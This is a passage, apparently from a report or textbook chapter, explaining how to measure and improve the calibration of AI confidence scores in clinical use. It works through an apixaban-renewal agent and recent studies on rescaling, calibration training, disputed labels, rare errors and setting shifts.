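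Averaging over all patients can hide a high error rate in one group, however the scores are binned. Suppose the agent gives 100 renewals a confidence of 0.90 and gets 90 right, so the ECE is 0. Ninety of the patients take no interacting drug, and the agent is right for 86 of them. The other ten have started ritonavir, and the agent is right for only four. Because all 100 have the same score, the clinic will find the problem only if it calculates accuracy separately for patients on interacting drugs.

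*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found this pattern in three kinds of model that classify patients' conditions. Calibration was much worse for patients who had the condition than for those who didn't. Patients without the condition usually outnumber those with it, so they dominate the average. *KAISEN* warns that an audit based on ECE alone will understate the worst miscalibration and may misidentify which way of dividing patients is the most troubling.

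### Four levels of calibration

Statisticians distinguish four levels of calibration for clinical risk models, which predict an event such as a heart attack (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*). For an agent's confidence score, the event can be a wrong recommendation.

| Level | Requirement | Example for predicted errors in apixaban renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average predicted risk equals the overall rate | Predicted risk averages 10%, and 10% of renewals are wrong |
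| Weak | The predictions are also neither too extreme nor too moderate overall | The spread of predicted risks is about right as well |
| Moderate | Among cases with a given predicted risk, the observed rate equals it | Of the renewals with a predicted risk of 10%, 10% are wrong |
| Strong | The same holds for every combination of patient characteristics | It also holds for 83-year-olds of 70 kg on ritonavir |

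Analysts test the weak level by fitting a line to log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by one minus the probability:

log-odds of the event = intercept + slope × log-odds of the predicted risk

The targets are an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A negative intercept means the predictions are too high, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts blocked heart arteries, built on data from 18 centres in Europe and America and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. In that test, the intercept was −1.04 and the slope was 0.63. The intercept alone would correct a predicted risk of 50 per cent to about 26 per cent.

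Poor calibration changes how many people receive treatment. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, which discriminated about equally well in a test on 2 million patients (AUROC 0.771 and 0.776). At a treatment threshold of 20 per cent predicted risk, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74. The other model had a slightly higher AUROC but overestimated risk, and it selected 206.

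*A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016), the paper that set out the four levels, proves that moderate calibration guarantees that decisions based on the model are not harmful, and it rejects strong calibration as unrealistic. But the guarantee applies to patients taken together. The renewals in the ritonavir example meet the moderate standard exactly, yet six of the ten patients on ritonavir get the wrong recommendation. A clinic can't test every combination of patient characteristics, but it can test the few groups where it already expects problems.

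Even for the moderate level, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. With fewer, they recommend estimating only the intercept and slope. If 2 per cent of an agent's renewals are wrong, a clinic would have to check about 10,000 to collect 200 errors. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, several studies present evidence for the first level in terms that suggest a higher one.

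### GPT-6 Sol and Jev

TypeSafe AI released Jev in September 2026. It is a decision model that returns a probability for each of a fixed set of options and writes no text. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) compared it that month with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which had to write a probability for every option along with its answer. The table shows the results on 1,373 medical exam questions and 915 difficult diagnostic cases, with GPT-6 Sol at its medium reasoning setting.

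| Measure | Jev, exam | GPT-6 Sol, exam | Jev, diagnosis | GPT-6 Sol, diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.8% | 82.7% | 59.8% | 82.4% |
| Average probability of chosen answer | 81.1% | 97.3% | 69.9% | 90.8% |
| ECE | 0.063 | 0.146 | 0.105 | 0.084 |
| AUROC | 0.845 | 0.801 | 0.645 | 0.768 |
| Answers at 0.9 or above | 52.9% | 93.2% | 17.3% | 71.1% |
| Accuracy of those answers | 93.4% | 85.9% | 75.9% | 91.1% |

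On the exam questions, GPT-6 Sol was right more often than Jev, but its probabilities were far too high. It gave a probability of 0.9 or more to 180 of its 237 errors, compared with 48 of Jev's 346. When GPT-6 Sol gave a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, it was right only 41 per cent of the time. A clinic that reviewed every answer with a probability below 0.9 would check 47 per cent of Jev's answers and miss 48 errors, compared with 7 per cent of GPT-6 Sol's answers and 180 missed errors.

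That comparison applies the same threshold to two models that use the scale differently. If the clinic instead keeps about the most confident half of each model's answers, GPT-6 Sol is right on 94.2 per cent of them and Jev on 93.9 per cent. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also compared the models across all possible thresholds by plotting the error rate among accepted answers against coverage and measuring the area under the curve. GPT-6 Sol did better, with 0.070 against Jev's 0.087. Its confidence scores were slightly worse than Jev's at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, but it made fewer errors. Jev's better calibration therefore gave it no advantage when the clinic could choose the threshold.

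The diagnostic cases show the difference between calibration and ranking more clearly. The difference in ECE between the two models was small enough to be chance, so a buyer who looked only at ECE would have rated them about equal. But Jev's AUROC was only 0.645. Even among the sixth of its answers that it gave a probability of 0.9 or more, about one in four was wrong, so no threshold would make Jev reliable on these cases.

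Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho ran each model once, and the public questions may have been in either model's training data. In their exploratory test with reasoning switched off, the probabilities GPT-6 Sol wrote out had a higher AUROC than its token probabilities, at 0.728 against 0.670 on the diagnostic cases and 0.786 against 0.560 on questions about research abstracts. Bentegeac and colleagues had earlier found that token probabilities did better than stated confidence, so developers can't assume that the method that works best on one generation of models will work best on the next.

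Both models rarely abstained. The correct option for 162 of the exam questions was "I don't know or cannot answer", but Jev chose it for only 10.5 per cent of them and GPT-6 Sol for 8.6 per cent. A hundred of these questions concerned an organ that doesn't exist, and on those GPT-6 Sol picked a substantive medical answer 63 times. Jev was right 17 of the 18 times it chose "I don't know", and GPT-6 Sol was right 14 of 16 times.

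The prompt did not warn either model that some questions might have no answer. In earlier work that Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite, such a warning raised GPT-4o's rate from 3.7 per cent to between 44 and 52 per cent. They did not test whether low probabilities would have flagged the unanswerable questions. For the apixaban renewal, offering the option "cannot determine the dose" is probably not enough unless the prompt also states when to use it.

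### Differences between model families and specialties

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* compared six models on 2,000 exam-style questions, 100 from each of 20 medical specialties. After each answer, the model rated its certainty from 0 to 100 in response to a second prompt. The expected calibration error (ECE) figures are averages over the specialties.

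| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Small differences in this table mean little. With 100 questions per specialty, a perfectly calibrated model that is right 90 per cent of the time would still show a gap of about 0.02 between confidence and accuracy by chance, and splitting the questions into bins widens that gap. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 is well within this noise, but both probably do differ from GPT-4o.

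GPT-5 was better calibrated than its smaller versions, but larger models are not reliably better calibrated. Byun and colleagues compared smaller and larger versions of three families of open models on medical images. Calibration improved with size in 8 of 15 comparisons and worsened in the other 7. All eight models were overconfident, including one that averaged 95 per cent confidence but was right only 65 per cent of the time.

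Calibration varied more by specialty than between the leading models. Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for skin diseases to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. The study didn't control for the difficulty or style of the questions, so the subject itself may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, a hospital that chose a model by its pooled ECE could get much worse calibration in some departments than in others.

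The study equates an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 with confident errors in at least one decision in ten. That holds only if the model is overconfident, because ECE doesn't show the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.151 for a model that was mostly underconfident.

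Nazzal wrote 45 synthetic cases in which the model, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano, had to decide whether Alzheimer's disease or depression was causing a patient's memory problems. The cases varied in how strongly the evidence favoured one diagnosis and in whether facts were missing or in conflict. On the 108 trials that had a correct answer, the model chose it 93.5 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 78.4 per cent. Its confidence scores distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones well, with an AUROC of about 0.87.

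The exception was moderate evidence of Alzheimer's disease mixed with signs of depression, where accuracy fell to 44 per cent while average confidence stayed at 73. Missing facts lowered the model's confidence by about five points, but conflicting facts had no measurable effect. This may explain the overconfidence, and it would be a serious weakness in an agent because patients' records often contain conflicting facts.

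The evidence for this weakness is thin. The 44 per cent accuracy comes from four right answers in nine trials, which were three cases in three wordings each. A model with a true accuracy of 73 per cent would get four or fewer right out of nine about 7 per cent of the time, and Nazzal's design had twelve such groups, any of which could have scored low by chance. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, made no errors on the same cases. The study is more useful for its method, which deliberately varies the evidence and then checks confidence in each condition.

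### Rescaling the scores

The simplest fixes adjust the model's confidence scores to match error rates more closely, without changing the model. Each requires a set of past cases with known answers, separate from the cases used to test the adjusted scores.

Temperature scaling works on logits, the raw scores that a model gives each option before it turns them into probabilities. It divides every logit by the same number, T:

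probability of option k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

This is the same calculation as the temperature setting used in sampling, but here the developer chooses the T that gives the highest overall probability to the right answers in the past cases. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. According to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), T is typically above 1 because such models are usually overconfident.

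The developer can apply this to the 100 renewals by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two options. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.98 becomes 0.88 and one of 0.92 becomes 0.77. But no value of T can move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, so the twenty wrong renewals would still be rated more likely right than wrong. A stated confidence of 100 per cent has infinite log-odds, so the developer has to replace it with a slightly lower figure before scaling.

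Platt scaling adds a second adjustable number:

new confidence = σ(a × z + b)

Here z is the log-odds of the old confidence, and σ again converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The constant b can shift all the scores down, which T can't do. With a = 10 and b = −26.9, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.93 and one of 0.92 becomes 0.08, close to what happened in the 100 renewals. But a curve this steep may not fit the next 100 renewals.

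Isotonic regression sorts past cases by score and uses the observed share of right answers at each level, without assuming any particular curve. It requires that this share never fall as the score rises, so where the share does fall, the method merges the neighbouring levels. Suppose equally many answers scored 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, and 70, 60 and 90 per cent of them were right. The first two levels merge, and both scores become 0.65, while 0.95 becomes 0.90. Because the method can fit almost any pattern, it can also fit chance variation in a small set of cases.

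Platt scaling and isotonic regression calibrate confidence scores well. Byun and colleagues applied them to the stated confidence of mid-sized models on medical image questions. Platt scaling cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.243 to 0.038 on questions with fixed answers and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended ones. Isotonic regression cut it slightly further, to 0.029 and 0.035. The best prompt change only reduced ECE to 0.356 on the open-ended questions.

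The AUROC did not improve. Platt scaling never changes the order of the scores, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one stays there. Isotonic regression can create ties but can't reverse the order either. Both methods use only the score, so they give the same new confidence to all patients who had the same old one, and the ten patients on ritonavir would still share a score of 0.90 with the other ninety.

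To change the order, the formula needs another source of information. Byun and colleagues added a hallucination score, h, based on how a model's answers vary when it sees the original image and a slightly altered copy:

new confidence = σ(a × c + b × h + d)

Here c is the original confidence, and past cases determine a, b and d. The AUROC rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points, and by 10.1 points for stated confidence on open questions. Most of the benefit appeared with 10 to 25 labelled cases, and it levelled off at 100 to 200, although the method needs 20 extra answers per question. For an apixaban agent, h could record whether the patient takes an interacting drug or lacks a recent creatinine result, which takes almost no effort to check.

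### Training a model to be calibrated

Developers can also train a model to be calibrated. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, had a model answer each medical image question ten times, then used a penalty modelled on the Brier score to push its stated confidence towards the share of right answers. If it was right six times in ten, the target was 0.6. Other penalties discouraged extreme confidence values, kept the model's answers close to the original ones, and lowered its confidence when blacking out the image reduced its accuracy.

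On one test set, a prompt-based method had an ECE of 0.050, against 0.184 for the trained version of Google's MedGemma. But the prompt-based method had a worse AUROC (0.693 against 0.926) and a worse Brier score (0.196 against 0.111). Its ECE was low because it moved most scores towards the average, much like the constant 0.80 for the apixaban renewals. On the hardest test set, where MedGemma was right less than a quarter of the time, training lowered its confidence scores and cut the ECE from 0.656 to 0.184, but the scores were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.514.

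Another approach is to train a model to give probabilities over fixed options instead of text. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) compared such a model with a text-writing model that had the same base and training images. The probabilities from the fixed-option model were far better calibrated in three of four kinds of task, with similar accuracy. In the fourth, counting cells, the text-writing model did better. The fixed-option model also had more detailed training targets and an extra component, so the output format may not explain all of the improvement.

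CURA (Clinical Uncertainty Risk Alignment) applies calibration training to hospital records. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, a different group from the developers of HetMedAgent, began with small language models that already specialised in medical text. They first trained each model to predict an outcome from a clinical note, such as death within seven days. They then froze it and used its internal representation of each note as the input to several small classifiers, whose predictions they averaged. The training of these classifiers combined three penalties:

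total loss = prediction loss + individual loss + cohort loss

The prediction loss penalises wrong risk estimates in the ordinary way. The individual loss compares the model's uncertainty with its error:

individual loss = −(1 − a) log u − a log(1 − u)

Here a is the probability the model gave to what actually happened, and u is the entropy of its prediction on a scale from 0 to 1. A confident wrong prediction has a low a and a low u, which makes the first term large. The cohort loss pulls the predicted risk towards the outcome rate among the patients with the most similar notes. It has the most weight where that rate is near one half.

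The largest set of published results is for a model called BioGPT. Its Brier score for predicting death within seven days fell from 0.032 to 0.015, and its AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.892. For death in hospital, the Brier score fell from 0.044 to 0.029, but the AUROC rose only from 0.621 to 0.641. The Brier score improved on all five tasks. The individual loss contributed more than the cohort loss, and using both gave the best results.

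Wang and colleagues also measured false reassurance, the share of patients with the bad outcome to whom the model had assigned both a risk and an uncertainty below 0.1. CURA had the lowest rate on four of the five tasks. The uncertainty in this test is calculated from the predicted risk and falls below 0.1 only when the risk is below about 1.3 per cent. The measure therefore counts patients who had the bad outcome, such as death, after the model put their risk below that level. This is useful, but a model could score perfectly by giving everyone a risk of 2 per cent, so the measure needs to appear alongside the others.

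Wang and colleagues tested CURA against averages of several models and of repeated runs with parts of the network switched off, but not against Platt or temperature scaling, two simple ways to rescale a model's predictions. They trained all the models with extra weight on the rarer outcome, which tends to distort predicted risks in a way that rescaling can often correct. Rescaling might therefore achieve some of CURA's advantage in calibration with much less work, but it would not explain the higher AUROC for death within seven days.

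CURA also needs full access to the model, and the tests used past notes from a single medical centre. CURA learns from outcomes that hospitals record routinely, such as deaths and lengths of stay. To train an apixaban agent the same way, a developer would need thousands of past renewals, each reliably labelled as having the right or wrong dose, and few hospitals record those labels.

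## Why clinical data make calibration difficult

Checking a model's calibration requires knowing the right answers. A pharmacist can work out an apixaban dose from the drug label, but for many other clinical questions, experts disagree about the answer, or treatment changes the outcome that would have shown which answer was right.

### When experts disagree about the answer

Suppose that 60 per cent of clinicians would continue apixaban in the patient who had a brain haemorrhage last year, and 40 per cent would stop it (invented figures). Developers usually reduce such opinions to one label by majority vote, so "continue" counts as correct and "stop" as an error. The table compares two models that both answer "continue" in 100 cases like this one.

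| Stated confidence | Gap from the majority label | Gap from individual opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

The majority label makes the model with a confidence of 0.95 look well calibrated and the model with a confidence of 0.60 look badly underconfident. But a clinician picked at random would agree with "continue" only 60 per cent of the time, so 0.60 is the more accurate score. The label also depends on which clinicians vote. If three clinicians decide each case, about 35 per cent of panels will have a majority for "stop".

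Rescaling confidence scores to fit majority labels can worsen their calibration against individual labels, as Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. They built an artificial dataset with three groups of cases, including one in which 70 per cent of the individual labels favoured one answer and 30 per cent another. Temperature scaling, fitted to the majority labels, cut the expected calibration error against those labels from 3.25 to 1.11 per cent. But it increased the error against the individual labels from 6.26 to 9.64 per cent, because it also raised confidence on the disputed group.

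The remedy is to calibrate against individual opinions. Tao and colleagues tried this on ordinary photographs, each labelled by about 51 people. Scaling to the majority label left an error of 4.29 per cent against individual labels. Scaling to one randomly drawn label per photograph left an error of about 1.5 per cent, and using all the labels did no better. Fitting a more flexible formula to the majority labels didn't help, which suggests that the error came from using majority labels.

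A hospital may therefore need only one opinion per case instead of a panel, provided that it assigns cases to clinicians at random. However, the photograph test used 5,000 images for fitting, and the skin disease tests used simulated dermatologists, so the medical evidence is weaker.

### Scoring a model against a range of opinions

Dermatologists often give a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of possible conditions, instead of one answer. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) scored models against such lists for photographs of skin conditions, with 419 possible diagnoses. The usual method gives a diagnosis 1 point for first place on a list, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. It adds up the points from all the dermatologists and treats the diagnosis with the highest total as the truth.

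Stutz and colleagues also turn the lists into a probability for each diagnosis, but they treat those probabilities as uncertain because a different handful of dermatologists would have produced different ones. Their program draws 1,000 sets of probabilities compatible with the lists. The model's score for the case is the share of draws in which the most probable diagnosis is among the model's top three.

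In one case, six dermatologists assessed the same lesion. One listed only melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and another didn't list it. Others ranked haemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, first. One model's top three included haemangioma but not melanoma, and it scored 0.70 or 0.52, depending on how the program combined the dermatologists' lists. Another model included both and scored 1 or 0.99. If haemangioma had been the only accepted label, both models would have counted as right.

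The leading diagnosis was clearly uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. A model's overall accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws. Sorting the conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty, but many cases still had evidence for more than one category, so any flag that depends on how dangerous the condition is would also be uncertain in those cases.

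The results also depend on how much the developer trusts the dermatologists, a setting with no correct value. The program mainly measures whether there are enough opinions to identify the leading diagnosis. If a thousand clinicians split 60 to 40 in favor of continuing apixaban, "continue" would come first in practically every draw, although the clinicians are still divided. In a case of equipoise, the model's confidence should be compared with the split itself.

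Disagreement among clinicians also limits how well anyone can score. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that an expert may do no better than a random labeller when the reference answer is very uncertain. If clinicians are evenly split over apixaban, an expert's answer and a coin toss would each match a randomly chosen colleague's answer half the time. Laboratory tests can't always settle the disagreement. In dermatology, even examining tissue under a microscope, the gold standard, produces only moderate agreement, according to *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025).

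A model's low score is easier to interpret alongside human scores. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses a leave-one-out design, which compares one dermatologist's diagnoses and the models' diagnoses with those of the remaining dermatologists. Three dermatologists had reviewed 716 of the available cases, but all three judged the images good enough to grade in only 318. A test restricted to those cases provides little information about the other photographs that patients send.

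### Unnecessary tests

In a 2026 study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, researchers at Clalit Health Services and Ben-Gurion University in Israel tested six commercial language models on a subject where doctors often disagree. Blizovsky (2026) reports in *Language models rarely recommend unnecessary tests*, an article in Hebrew, that the researchers wrote 225 scenarios based on 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against low-value care. Some scenarios called for no test or treatment. Matched versions added details that justified one, so the researchers could count both unnecessary tests and wrongly withheld ones.

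Swan (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* that chatbots correctly advised against unnecessary care in 94.6 per cent of cases and wrongly advised against necessary care in 0.6 per cent. They did much worse where guidance is disputed, recommending unneeded electrocardiograms for low-risk patients in 28.3 per cent of responses and unneeded ultrasounds for small thyroid nodules found by chance in 42.8 per cent.

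These figures are error rates, so they don't show whether the models were also less confident on the disputed topics. If the models had given every answer a confidence of 95 per cent, the scores would have looked well calibrated across all the unnecessary tests, even though only 57 per cent of the thyroid answers were right. A hospital should therefore check calibration separately for topics on which its clinicians disagree.

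It is also debatable how many of the thyroid answers were errors, because the study took the campaign's recommendation as correct and some doctors would have ordered the scan. But disagreement among doctors doesn't excuse inconsistency between chatbots. Guy Laban, one of the researchers, told Swan that different chatbots could give sharply conflicting advice on identical cases, with rates of unnecessary testing from below 10 per cent to 80 per cent. A patient's advice would then depend heavily on which chatbot the clinic had bought.

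### Certainty of the evidence and confidence in reading it

Experts sometimes disagree because the research is weak. Guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. This rating describes the studies, whereas a model's confidence should describe how likely the model is to have found and read them correctly. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* (Zhang and Fu, 2026) recommends reporting the two separately, because they can differ and call for different responses.

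| | Model confident in its reading | Model unsure of its reading |
|---|---|---|
| High-certainty evidence | Give the recommendation | Check the sources first |
| Low-certainty evidence | Set out the options and state that the evidence is weak | Check the sources, then set out the options |

The evidence on continuing apixaban after a brain haemorrhage could have a low GRADE rating while the agent's confidence that it has read the studies correctly is 95 per cent. A single combined score would hide that difference. GRADE ratings aren't probabilities, so there is no sound way to convert "low" into a number and average it with the agent's confidence.

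Zhang and Fu were commenting on Quicker, an agent system that drafts guideline recommendations. In its developers' tests, only about 72 per cent of the numbers it extracted from studies were correct, so its summary could have been wrong even if the trials were strong. Quicker also sometimes rated the evidence lower than it deserved. A model's mistakes can therefore affect the GRADE rating, and an agent's low ratings need checking too.

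Zhang and Fu propose that the system hand over a case when the model's confidence is low, but not merely because the evidence is weak. Otherwise, it could withhold well-supported recommendations and delay care. They suggest testing the confidence scores against the judgements of guideline panels, among other methods. But panels can also disagree, so the problem of disputed answers remains. Zhang and Fu haven't tested any of these proposals.

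### Errors too rare to count

A clinic can agree on every answer and still have too few cases to verify a low error rate. Suppose a pharmacist checks 300 apixaban renewals and finds no wrong dose. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n correct renewals in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule of three comes from finding the rate at which that chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

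The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 renewals, the clinic can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. But an agent with an error rate of 0.5 per cent would get through 300 renewals without a mistake about 22 per cent of the time, and it would produce about 50 wrong doses in every 10,000 renewals.

The clinic needs 3,000 renewals without an error to show that the error rate is below 0.1 per cent, and 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01 per cent. If one dose is wrong, it needs about 475 renewals, instead of 300, to show that the rate is below 1 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to confidence scores. If an agent scores some renewals at 0.999, the clinic needs about 3,000 of them, all correct, to show that no more than one in a thousand is wrong.

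The rule also assumes that the pharmacist notices every error and that the renewals are a random sample. If the pharmacist catches 80 per cent of errors, 300 clean reviews only show that the rate is below 1.25 per cent. And a clean result overall says little about a small group. If 10 of the 300 patients take an interacting drug such as ritonavir, the error rate in that group could still be as high as 26 per cent. (The exact formula gives this figure, since 3/n is too rough for ten cases.)

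A clinic can review more patients from high-risk groups, but if one patient in thirty takes an interacting drug, it has to go through about 9,000 renewals to find 300 of them. Several hospitals could pool their cases if they run the same version of the agent. Developers can also write test cases with known answers. Three hundred invented patients on ritonavir would show whether the agent handles the interaction, but not how common such patients are or how messy their records are.

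Counting wrong doses instead of bleeds also helps. Most wrong doses don't cause a recorded bleed, so a clinic that counts bleeds will need far more cases to detect a problem and will detect it much later.

### When the setting changes

Suppose an agent's predicted error risks are accurate at a hospital where 2 per cent of renewals are wrong. A second hospital treats more patients with kidney disease, and 10 per cent of its renewals are wrong. If the predictions separate right from wrong renewals equally well at both hospitals, the odds of an error at any given predicted risk are about 5.4 times as high at the second. A renewal there with a predicted risk of 5 per cent has an actual risk of about 22 per cent. If the second hospital flags only renewals with a predicted risk above 10 per cent, it will miss that renewal.

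Changes in how a hospital records data can also worsen calibration. European laboratories often report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and the 1.5 mg/dL cut-off is about 133 µmol/L. An agent that misread the unit could score a normal result as a severe abnormality.

Models often perform worse when they are used in a new setting. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (Toma and Yusupov, 2026) cites a systematic review in which most radiology algorithms did worse on external data, many by a clinically meaningful amount. It also cites pneumonia detectors that had learned features of particular hospitals instead of signs of disease. These findings concern performance in general, but calibration can also get worse. For example, when MedGemma labelled tissue images from an external source as smooth muscle, it was confident but usually wrong.

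A new model version can also make a calibration obsolete, even if the patients stay the same. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson, 2026) compared models' answers with the official grades of the US Preventive Services Task Force, which assesses screening and other preventive care. The best model's agreement with the grades rose from 85.92 to 94.37 per cent between two rounds of tests. The study did not measure confidence, but if confidence scores had stayed around 0.86 after such a rise, they would be too low, and a clinic that kept its old threshold would review many correct answers.

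Without any labels, a clinic can track the share of cases flagged, the average confidence and the share of records without a creatinine result. If that last figure doubles after a software update, staff can find out within days. They can tell from these measures that something has changed, but not whether the agent makes more errors.

To check calibration, the clinic has to compare the number of errors the scores predict with the number reviewers find. Suppose the scores predict 4 errors in 200 renewals and reviewers find 7. An excess at least this large would occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time, so it is weak evidence that the scores predict too few errors. If reviewers check 1,000 renewals and find 35 errors where the scores predicted 20, the excess is proportionally the same but would occur by chance well under 1 per cent of the time.

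The clinic can then recalibrate on its own cases. If it has few errors to learn from, it should change as little as possible, for example by shifting all the predicted risks up or down together. But a general shift is wrong if the problem affects only one group. Raising every patient's predicted risk because the agent mishandles ritonavir would flag many safe renewals and might still leave the dangerous ones below the threshold. Before switching to a new model version, a hospital can rerun a fixed set of its own past cases on it to separate changes in the model from changes in the patients.

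### When treatment changes the outcome

Some scores predict what will happen to the patient, not whether the recommendation is correct. If clinicians act on such a score, they can prevent the event it predicts.

Suppose an agent correctly estimates that 100 patients each have a 20 per cent chance of a serious bleed over the next year if their treatment stays the same. It flags them all, clinicians adjust their drugs, and only 8 have a serious bleed. An analyst comparing predictions with outcomes would conclude that the predicted risk was two and a half times too high. If the developer then rescales these predictions to 8 per cent and the threshold for a flag is 10 per cent, the agent will not flag the next 100 such patients, and about 20 of them will have a serious bleed if their treatment stays the same.

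The agent should therefore state what its prediction assumes, such as "the risk if the patient continues 5 mg". The clinic also has to record what clinicians did after each flag. It can't simply measure calibration in patients whose treatment stayed the same, because clinicians tend to leave treatment alone when they think the risk is lower. Adjusting for the clinicians' reasons requires data on those reasons, which medical records often lack.

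In a silent-mode trial, the software records its scores without showing them to anyone, so the flags cannot affect treatment. The outcomes show how the score performs under existing care, not what would happen to untreated patients, because clinicians still treat patients on their own judgement. Withholding flags at random after launch would give better evidence about their effect, but it would be hard to justify for a suspected overdose of a blood thinner.

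The reverse problem is a self-fulfilling prediction. Suppose a model gives 100 unconscious patients a 5 per cent chance of recovery after cardiac arrest, when 30 of them would recover with continued care (the figures are again invented). If doctors withdraw life support from all of them because of the score, almost none will recover. The prediction will look accurate, and recalibrating on these records will not reveal the mistake. Detecting it requires records of similar patients whose treatment continued regardless of their score.

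The agent's recommendation can also influence the label used to judge it. If a pharmacist sees the agent's recommendation of 5 mg and approves it without much thought, the record will list 5 mg as the right dose. A clinic that wants labels for calibration should have someone work out the dose from the patient's record before seeing the agent's answer.

### Cases that nobody reviews

In normal use, a clinic learns the right answer mostly for flagged cases, because those are the ones someone reviews. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 renewals and flags 1,000, of which 200 turn out to be wrong. The table shows how much the agent's sensitivity depends on the number of errors among the 9,000 it did not flag.

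| Error rate among unflagged renewals | Errors missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 90 | 69% |
| 3% | 270 | 43% |

The flagged cases can't show which row is true. The absence of complaints can't either, because a patient on the wrong dose may feel well, or may have a stroke and go to another hospital.

The remedy is to review a random sample of unflagged cases. If a pharmacist checks 300 of the 9,000 and finds 3 errors, the estimated error rate is 1 per cent, or about 90 missed errors. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent, or roughly 19 to 260 missed errors, so sensitivity could lie between 43 and 91 per cent. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many reviews.

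At five minutes each, the 300 random reviews take 25 hours and find three errors. The same time spent on flagged cases would find about 60. The random reviews are the only part of the routine that estimates how many errors the flags miss, but a busy clinic will be tempted to drop them because they find so few errors.

The clinic can reduce the cost by sampling some cases more heavily, such as those just below the threshold or those involving dangerous drugs. Each error then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

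estimated errors = Σ 1 / (chance that the case was selected)

The total number of errors is estimated by adding up the errors reviewers find, each weighted by the inverse of its chance of review. An error counts as 5 in a group where the clinic reviews one case in five, and as 80 where it reviews one in eighty. Reviewing more cases near the threshold improves the estimate there, but a single error in the thinly sampled group can change the total substantially. Every unflagged case also needs some chance of review.

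Zhang and Fu propose targeted checks of the steps where Quicker is known to be weakest, to keep most of its speed advantage. These checks would probably find more errors in the same time than random review, but by themselves they can't show how many errors remain in the unchecked steps.

### From a group to one patient

A clinic may have good labels, enough cases and a stable setting, and find that 90 of 100 renewals with a confidence of 0.90 are right. The next patient's renewal at that confidence may still have a higher or lower chance of being right, because the patient also belongs to other groups, for which accuracy may differ.

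In the earlier example, the agent was right for 96 per cent of patients who took no interacting drug but only 40 per cent of those on ritonavir. One model could give every renewal a confidence of 0.90, the agent's overall accuracy, and another could give 0.96 to the first group and 0.40 to the second. Both would be calibrated, yet a patient on ritonavir would get 0.90 from one and 0.40 from the other. Calibration therefore doesn't determine a single correct probability for a patient.

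The 0.40 figure is more useful because it accounts for a relevant fact, and the second model would also have the better Brier score (0.062 against 0.090). But narrowing the group has a limit. The clinic could next restrict it to patients on ritonavir who are over 80, then to those who weigh 70 kg, and the number of past cases would shrink each time. Eventually the group would contain only the patient, leaving no past cases from which to measure a frequency.

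Some philosophers and statisticians think probability applies only to groups or repeated events. Others treat it as a degree of belief, so 0.40 is a reasonable level of confidence given what the clinic knows about this patient. On either view, the clinic can test the number only by looking at many cases.

Toma and Yusupov make a related argument about a pneumonia detector with 95 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity. Those figures don't show whether a particular patient's positive result is correct or a false alarm. They accept that a model can estimate a patient's risk, at 0.87 for instance, but not that it can provide the certainty a diagnosis often requires. The argument is correct, but it also applies to clinicians, whose experience comes from other patients too. If 10 per cent of the patients tested have pneumonia, about 51 per cent of the detector's positive results are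 correct, which is a good reason to look for more evidence before treating.

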